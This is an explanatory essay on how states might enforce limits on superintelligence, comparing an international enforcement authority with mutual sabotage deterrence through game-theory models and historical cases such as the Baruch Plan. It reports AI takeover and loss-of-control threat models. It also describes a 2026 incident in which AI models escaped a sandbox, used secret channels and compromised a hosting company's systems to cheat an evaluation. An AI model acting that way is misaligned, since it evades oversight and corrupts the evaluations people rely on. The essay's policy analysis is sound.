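# Enforcing limits on dangerous AI: one international authority or mutual threats of sabotage

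## The problem of enforcing limits on AI between states

Enforcing limits on artificial intelligence (AI) between states means getting governments to keep to them when no higher authority can make them do so. These limits usually ban or slow the development of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would outclass the best people at, for example, weapons design, codebreaking, persuasion and scientific research. No such system exists yet. The United States and China matter most here because their companies build the most capable AI and both countries have nuclear weapons, so neither can simply coerce the other. Proposals differ mainly over whether one international body or the rival states themselves should enforce the limits.

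### Two reasons to fear a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state has a motive to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it finishes, whether or not the rival could control the result. A rival that kept control could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, itself included. The paper treats AI much as Cold War strategists treated nuclear weapons. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.

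The fear of domination rests largely on what superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other partly because each could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues list inventions that would remove this ability: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose missile submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and a shield that stops any missiles that survive. A state with these inventions would hold what they call a strategic monopoly. A lesser capability, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack, would let its owner subdue rivals without changing the nuclear balance.

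Although all of this is conjecture, a government that waits for proof may find that it can no longer act, and that alone makes an early attack tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries went on to build large arsenals, so the cases are good evidence that early attacks are tempting but poor evidence that states carry them out.

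The fear of losing control centres on an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies would match the raw pace of a million researchers. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Developers would have to control this process from the first step with safeguards that are only partly reliable, and they could not rehearse the later stages at scale without running the risk they wanted to study. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, though nobody has run one.

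Borders would give little protection against a catastrophic failure to control AI. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* points out that such a failure would strike members and non-members of any alliance alike. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) calls this condition "survival interdependence", a term from the late political scientist Nathan Sears, meaning that each state's survival depends on what other states do, whether or not they recognise it.

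In July 2026, models belonging to the American company OpenAI broke out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing), communicated over secret channels and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. The damage was small, but the incident is evidence that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its systems. The claim that a more capable system would endanger whole states is still a forecast. Gunitsky also warns against relying on prominent AI figures' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which are often between 10 and 25 per cent. There are no past cases to count, so these estimates express only personal confidence.

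The two fears lead to different policies. A government that fears only domination has good reason to race. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reasons this way in *2028 AI leadership*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI, so the United States should not make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. A government that fears only losing control would want nobody to finish the race, including itself.

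### Calls for limits in 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that such a system would take the resources people need to live. They conclude that governments must halt large-scale development of general AI everywhere. An online supplement to the book, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, says that signatories would monitor compliance and might have to use military force against a state that pressed ahead despite international pressure.

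Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone who understands the danger to defy a ban. They note that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die. In their view, people who expect cheating are picturing a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that real officials may well reason like that, and that in a race they could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A ban will need little enforcement if leaders come to share Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty, but much more if they see a gamble with good odds.

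In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a swarm of misaligned agents behaves; within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

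- outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, his term for AI that builds better AI.

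Amodei's essay drew several kinds of criticism. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright prohibition now, before another warning shot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Beijing's objection bears most directly on enforcement, because China will try to escape a limit it regards as containment. Amodei would keep American restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in response, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

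### Why nobody can make a great power comply

Inside a country, a regulator can fine an AI company, a court can order it to close a data centre, and the police can enforce the order. No institution has comparable power over states. The closest is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council could enforce an AI limit against either of them only if that state chose not to use its veto.

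Strong states sometimes coerce weaker ones. In June 2025 the United States struck Iran to try to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on AI. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data centre in China or the United States could bring nuclear retaliation. Even a small, poor state can hold out against years of pressure, as North Korea did in building its nuclear arsenal.

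Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident the other is also constrained. She is more hopeful, however, that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

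The United States and China are far from agreeing to enforceable limits on AI. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". Before he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News and other reporters that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", and that it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not oblige either country to stop any AI work.

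### Describing a limit and a threat

A workable limit has to refer to something that outsiders can measure. Many proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between compute and performance on standard benchmarks, and compute comes from chips, which inspectors can find and count. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement on superintelligence gives an example of such a limit. The draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP. It would prohibit post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP, and all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations.

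A red line is an act that states announce in advance as the trigger for a response. Training beyond 10²⁴ FLOP could be one, and the start of an intelligence recursion could be another. The second is closer to the actual danger but much harder to identify, because two governments could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether its AI research had become fully autonomous.

Verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such checks for nuclear weapons in the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a treaty proposal on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an AI example in which the United States and China each agree to decommission a data centre and want to confirm that the other has done it. Time is a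 serious obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier verification systems took decades to build, and that "We don’t have that long."

Threats can deter by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A government that expects foreign hackers to ruin its training run, for example, may decide not to pay for one. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, such as trade sanctions or an attack on the violator's electricity grid. A state that can't reach the project itself can't threaten denial, but it can still threaten punishment if it is able to hurt the state behind the project.

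International lawyers and strategists also distinguish preventive force, used against a threat that may arise later, from pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen. Bombing aircraft as they taxi out for a raid would be pre-emptive. Russell's proposed strikes on the Soviet Union would have been preventive. An attack on an AI project would also be preventive in nearly every case, since a model still in training has not yet harmed anyone.

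### Two answers and a mixture

One answer is a central enforcement authority, an international body that can order and carry out coercion against a state that breaks an AI limit. It would inspect data centres, rule on whether a breach had occurred, and enforce its rulings, perhaps by cutting off the supply of chips and, as a last resort, by using force. It would apply the same rule to every state, and no government would have to guess how its rivals might react. But it would face the same obstacle as the Security Council, because compelling the United States or China would require power that neither has ever handed over. If the body did gain that power, the rest of the world would have reason to fear it.

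The other answer, mutual sabotage deterrence, is meant to work without such a body, since none exists. Rivals restrain one another by threatening to disable any dangerous AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. They believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position and that deterrence needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. But each government would judge for itself, on evidence from its own spies, whether a rival had gone too far and should be attacked.

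In a hybrid design, an international body verifies compliance and states enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI, proposes an agreement of this kind. The agreement's first article requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-members, but does not require members to enforce the ban on non-members themselves.

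### Questions for any design

Somebody who has to choose between these arrangements can put the same questions to each of them.

- Can anyone see a breach? Satellites can spot a very large data centre. They cannot show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new AI.
- Who decides that a breach has happened? Under MAIM a state can expect to lose its project if any single rival finds the risk unacceptable. An international body would need a voting rule or a fixed number, and states would fight over both.
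- Would action work? An attack can wreck a building or a training run and leave the researchers, their knowledge and their spare chips untouched. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves speak of postponing superintelligence, so the thing to estimate is how much time an attack buys.
- What if the action is mistaken? An attacker might destroy a data centre that only runs consumer services. The opposite error is possible as well: training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and a government could take a fault in its own software for a foreign attack and hit back.
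- Who restrains the enforcer? The proposal *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* splits the power to halt AI between a central body and states, as a guard against tyranny by either. Rival saboteurs need restraint too, since a government that disables everyone else's project may be tempted to finish its own.

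## Deciding whether an agreement can enforce itself

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. The economist Lester Telser (1980) gave the idea its standard form in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, where a party walks away only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing. No outsider rules on whether somebody broke the terms or whether a breach was deliberate, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement (Telser, 1987).

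Under third-party enforcement, an actor with authority over the parties judges breaches and punishes them. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China, so it matters how much a self-enforcing agreement could achieve.

### A model of repeated restraint

Game theorists usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two states decide every three months whether to restrain their AI projects or race. The table shows one state's payoffs per round, with invented numbers and the standard letter for each. The other state's payoffs mirror these.

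| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **State races** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the states play only once, both race, because each gets more by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

Repetition can change this. Let each state restrain itself until it sees the other racing, and then race for ever. The discount factor, d, is the weight a government puts on a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. Impatience lowers d, and so does a belief that the game may soon be over. A state that keeps the agreement receives 3 in every round, worth R/(1−d) in total. A cheat receives 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth T + dP/(1−d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

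R/(1−d) ≥ T + dP/(1−d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

Slower detection raises the minimum d at which the agreement can enforce itself. A state that can cheat unseen for k rounds collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, so the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.84 if cheating goes unseen for a year (four rounds), and at least 0.94 if it goes unseen for three years.

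The term dᵏ is the weight a government gives to payoffs that come after the detection lag. If the lag is one year, the government has to value next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's, and most governments probably do. But a leader might see a 30 per cent chance each year that new technology will make the agreement irrelevant, and discount the future by another 5 per cent. That leader would give next year a weight of about 0.67 and the year after about 0.44, so an agreement would hold if inspectors caught cheating within a year but fail if they needed two. Agreements to prevent superintelligence are therefore weaker when leaders expect it soon.

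The political scientist James Fearon derived a similar condition for continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He also found that, between equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to enforce than even ones. In the example above, suppose restraint gives one state 4 per round and the other 2. The favoured state now needs a d of only 0.25, but the other needs 0.75, and the agreement fails if that state's d is lower.

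A known end date would also weaken the agreement. Both sides would cheat in the last round, so each, expecting this, would cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Fearon thinks this matters little in practice because uncertainty about the date can restore cooperation. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose has no known end date, since it would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

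Fearon's clearest example of a self-enforcing agreement is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union could each easily tell if the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and could respond by resuming their own. They had spent six years negotiating a ban on all tests, but could not agree on how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow or how inspectors would conduct them. Both sides could also tolerate learning of a breach after it happened, because no single atmospheric test would win the Cold War.

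### When one breach can win everything

The threat of retaliation can enforce an agreement only if the victim would still be able to retaliate. Fearon notes in a footnote about civil wars that a faction that seizes the state can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. Superintelligence might let a state do the same to its rivals.

To put this in the model, suppose that one round of cheating has a probability w of winning a decisive prize worth V, which ends the game. If the attempt fails, the rival notices and both race from then on. Take d = 0.9, roughly the quarterly equivalent of the worried leader's 0.67 a year. Staying in the agreement is worth 3/(1−0.9) = 30. A failed attempt is worth 5 for the first round and 9 for all the later ones, or 14 altogether. Cheating pays once

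wV + (1−w) × 14 > 30.

V has to exceed 174 if the chance of success is one in ten, but only 46 if the chance is even. The lower figure is about one and a half times the value of keeping the agreement forever. Patience doesn't help much here, because a winner never faces the later rounds in which the punishment would come.

Suspicion makes an agreement harder to sustain, because even a government with no wish to dominate anyone might cheat out of fear. Suppose a restrained state believes there is a 5 per cent chance each round that its rival will secretly win and leave it with nothing. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 21. If open racing is still worth 1 a round, the thresholds for V fall from 174 to 81 and from 46 to 27.

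So the size of V matters a great deal, and experts disagree about it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that superintelligence could strip a nuclear power of its ability to retaliate. Fearon doubts this in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a disarming first strike or a perfect missile shield would be hugely complex and that nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from networks and other ways of delivering warheads, so even a state with a massive economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, V is large but far less than the value of world domination. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about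 the technology. An agreement can therefore still break down if leaders overestimate V.

Fear of losing control, by contrast, makes a state more willing to keep the agreement. Let a controlled win be worth 200, and let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its own system. If losing control is worth zero, the expected value of winning is V = 200(1−q). A state with a one-in-ten chance of winning would then keep the agreement once q reached 13 per cent, while a state with an even chance would need q to reach 77 per cent. If losing control is instead worth −200, these thresholds fall to 6.5 and 38.5 per cent.

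On this harsher accounting, a state that believed the 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe that prominent AI figures often give would hold back if it was unlikely to win, but not if it was the front-runner. V would be negative for any leader who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation of near-certain disaster, but each government has to guess what the other believes. A leader may also accept that the danger is real and still think the safeguards at their own country's laboratory are good enough.

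### Martin and Kelly's case for restraint

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each country. This would be false in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It could be true if the contest is a different game, or if the two states expect to keep playing and can detect cheating soon enough.

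Babic and Wong (2026) compare the contest to a different game, the stag hunt, and there is a decent case for that view. In a stag hunt, hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Hunting together is the better outcome, and no hunter gains by leaving the joint hunt, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should go after the rabbit. The stag represents benefits that include preventing mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation or a reckless use of AI in a conflict.

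In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by attacking the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, then argue that the highest payoff is too high. This is because racing raises the risk of an AI takeover, of misuse by whoever controls the system and of preventive war, and because the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. They concede that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and add that a state can influence what its rival does.

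Even in a stag hunt, each state needs some confidence that the other will restrain itself, and how much depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, mutual restraint, at 3, becomes the best outcome. A state should then restrain itself in a single round if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. But if being left behind means being dominated, and a government scores that at −10 instead of 0, the required probability rises to about 92 per cent.

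The rest of the case depends on verification. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day after the first article, argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If so, the detection lag is short and their first claim is much more plausible. It would still fail for a state that saw a good chance of winning a large prize before the next audit. Their conclusion is best read as the conditional claim that restraint is rational for both countries if audits are quick and neither expects a decisive win that it could control.

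The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) doubts that any agreement would bind the United States and China equally. It says China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. NIPP expects American courts to hold American companies to the rules, more or less, and the Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies ignore them. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

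The asymmetry is a fair worry, although nobody can prove in advance that a government intends to cheat. Suppose an American breach were detected within one round and a Chinese breach within four. For the agreement to hold in the basic model, the American government would need a d of at least 0.5 and the Chinese government at least 0.84. The remedy is to shorten the longer lag, for instance with more intrusive inspections in China. Wagman reasonably accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and have serious enough consequences, to make compliance the better strategy.

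### Agreeing on terms

States must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and the conditions that help enforcement can make bargaining harder. Fearon models negotiation as a war of attrition in which both sides hold out for their preferred deal. The more they care about the future, the more a better deal is worth to them and the less they mind delay. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, the two sides settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait from one year to two. That delay could use up all the time available for an agreement on superintelligence, though it would hardly matter in a border dispute.

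Fearon reads the early Cold War this way. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American official who expects the country's lead in chips to widen has the same reason to wait.

China will probably want the opposite terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade. In Fearon's model, such a threat makes having no agreement worse for China, so China will tolerate worse terms. The design of the limit may also help bring China to agree, with less coercion. If both countries have to slow down in proportion, the American lead survives. A fixed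 ceiling on training, like the one in MIRI's draft, lets whichever country is behind catch up to the ceiling. That makes the deal more even, and so easier to enforce, but requires the United States to give up more.

An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the existing balance of power. This is a good argument for signing an agreement, but a close race also makes the agreement harder to keep, since each side has a better chance of winning by cheating. In the model above, raising that chance from 10 to 50 per cent cut the prize needed to make cheating worthwhile by almost three quarters.

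In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments agree to depart from what they would have done anyway only as far as they can enforce. A good record of compliance with existing treaties is therefore weak evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold without enforcement, because the ban would require a far greater departure than most of those treaties do. Fearon accepts that governments select agreements this way, but thinks that disagreement over terms was the bigger obstacle in the early Cold War.

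When enforcement looks impossible, Fearon expects governments to discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all. US–China relations on AI look much like this so far. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments recently held their first official dialogue on AI and made it a standing mechanism. That is more than many people expected, but it does not limit either country's training runs.

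The number of parties also matters. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a self-enforcing agreement can hold many countries only when they gain little more by cooperating than by acting alone. When the gains are large, countries are more tempted to stay out and leave the effort to others. An agreement on AI has an advantage over one on the climate because few countries can currently build the most capable systems.

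### Shutting violators out

The punishment in the basic model is weak, because the injured state just goes back to racing. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro describe a stronger punishment that needs no force, in which members of an agreement shut a violator out of the benefits of membership. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, works partly this way, by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

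If outcasting lowers a caught cheat's payoff from 1 to −1 per round, the discount factor d needed to sustain restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.33, or from 0.84 to 0.76 when detection takes four rounds. With a decisive prize at stake and d back at 0.9, outcasting raises the prize above which a state would cheat from 174 to 336 if the state has a one-in-ten chance of winning, but only from 46 to 64 if it has an even chance. Outcasting is therefore good at deterring states that are unlikely to win, but does little to deter a state that expects to win.

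Advanced chips are an obvious thing to withhold from a violator. Very few companies can make them, and an AI project that stops receiving them falls behind as its rivals upgrade. Members could also cut the violator off from spare parts, chip-making machines and rented computing power abroad. But this approach has several difficulties.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so a threat to cut China off has less force than it would against a normal customer. Washington could sell China more chips in exchange for compliance and stop if China cheated. But the chips already delivered would keep working and would improve China's chances in a secret project. The sales would have to be large enough that losing them would hurt China, without being so large that they decided the race, and it isn't obvious that any quantity meets both conditions.

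Export controls hurt the suppliers too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that the American chip companies Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell earned more in China than at home, and that the industry's trade association warned that the controls could harm the American chip industry without advancing national security. China also has leverage through its rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and companies on both sides find ways to reroute supplies. Mutual dependence is useful, though, because it gives China something to withhold if the United States cheats, which an agreement between equals requires.

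Exclusion can also work on companies. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which firms would join partly to avoid losing access to lucrative markets. The cartel would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, which might include watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that traditional arms control would work, because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and checking them would expose military and commercial secrets. The cartel would not by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence, but market access could similarly reward compliance with a limit on it inside countries whose governments cannot easily punish one another.

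### What a third-party enforcer adds

Under a self-enforcing agreement, each side decides for itself whether the other has cheated, and an innocent fault can end cooperation for good. A third party trusted by both sides could distinguish accidents from deliberate breaches and set a penalty short of ending the agreement. It would not need the power to coerce them, provided they were willing to act on its findings.

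An enforcer could also organise the punishment of a violator. Each country that sells chips or chip-making equipment would rather the others gave up their sales than give up its own. An enforcer could order them all to stop supplying the violator at the same time, and penalise any that continued. Members could do some of this without an enforcer by agreeing to shut out any country that kept supplying a violator, but that threat is hard to believe when the supplier is a close ally.

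Neither service is enough if one successful breach can win everything. In the basic model, a state with an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 will cheat. The prospect of a later fine or embargo may not stop it, because the winner could ignore both. The enforcer would have to step in before the project finished. If it could stop four out of five attempts, the cheat's chance of success would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and the smallest prize that makes cheating worthwhile would rise from 46 to 174. Rivals' threats of sabotage are also meant to lower the chance of success, but without a central body.

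A state choosing between these arrangements can therefore start by estimating what a country could gain by breaking an agreement. If a breach would bring only a modest lead and be discovered within months, an even-handed agreement backed by the threat of exclusion could hold without an enforcer. But someone must be able to halt a project while it is still running if a breach could bring lasting dominance and leaders think they could control the result.

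## Giving one international body the power to compel

Proposals for a central authority over AI range from an inspection agency to a single world laboratory. The best-known model is a plan for atomic energy that the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan when only the United States had atomic bombs. It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, and to license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would have been allowed to research atomic explosives. This would have made inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would have been a breach, whatever its stated purpose.

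In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted the treaty to set the penalties in advance and wanted them imposed quickly, since a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. He asked the Security Council's five permanent members to give up their veto in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not say whose forces would punish a violator.

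The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy won a vote of ten to nothing, which Truman celebrated in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, however, and the plan was of little use without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and keep its veto, while Baruch offered to give up American bombs only once the controls were working. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Dropping the no-veto clause might therefore not have saved the plan. An AI treaty would face the same dispute over who gives something up first, since the leading country would want inspectors in place before it stopped work.

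### Four degrees of power

| What the body can do | Who votes | Is there a veto? | Who supplies the force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report | A board of member states | Not on the finding, but the Security Council's permanent members can veto action on it | States, with or without the Council's approval |
| Order sanctions | A council of member states | Only if the treaty grants one | Members, by cutting off chips and trade |
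| Run the only permitted frontier project | The project's governing board | The main proposals leave this open | Members, who shut down other projects at home and embargo outsiders |
| Use its own force | A governing council | A great power's veto would make it immune | The body itself |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual example of a body that inspects and reports. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can find a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a similar process for AI. Members would declare their large concentrations of advanced chips, negotiate access for independent evaluators, and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. They would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. The draft leaves the creation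 of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, so until that agency exists, a case against the United States or China would end with a veto.

Barring an accused state from voting would not be enough, because states also protect their allies. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* gives the example of Syria, which escaped punishment for its chemical weapons after Russia vetoed Security Council action.

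A body with power to order sanctions could avoid this by deciding by qualified majority. Once inspectors reported a breach, its council would vote, and if the vote passed, every member would have to stop supplying the violator. The World Trade Organization goes further in trade disputes by authorising retaliation unless every member objects, including the one that won the case. The United States still obstructed it by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, the appeals body could no longer hear cases. A large state can do similar damage to any institution that needs its money, experts or consent to appointments.

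Even prompt sanctions would do little to deter a state that is ahead in AI. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* adds that advanced AI could help such a state replace what it lost to sanctions, and that China's growing chip industry will weaken the threat further.

If sanctions failed, an armed international body could order a project to shut down and attack it if it did not comply. None of the main AI proposals gives an international body an army. A force strong enough to coerce the United States or China would have to rival their armed forces, and a weaker one could enforce the rule only against other states. Members could lend the body troops for each operation, but the states with the strongest forces could then withhold theirs, which amounts to a veto.

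*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources that could coerce without soldiers. It would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and cut off any user who broke the rules. It would begin with streamlined decision-making modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could bind member governments by majority vote. It could then respond to a breach with coercion within minutes. But the organisation would have this power only while it held the facilities, and a facility's host country could send in troops. States could also halt the organisation's work, as a safeguard against tyranny.

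### A single permitted project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for a monopoly. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set size, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 20 times that figure, so the ban would have stopped companies from training the kind of model they were already selling.

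Member governments would enforce the limits themselves. Each would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to prevent oversized training runs. The companies could do this because they already track the size of customers' jobs. Governments would check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. This embargo is the strongest coercive measure Hausenloy and colleagues propose, and a country with its own chip industry could withstand it. They leave out the legal rules needed to enforce the ban and whether governments would agree to it.

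Inside the consortium, researchers would start from models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to more capable models. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with computers cut off from the internet and researchers working in separate compartments. Any country could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines, but few people would have access to the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation could slow safety research. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though this would be somewhat less secure.

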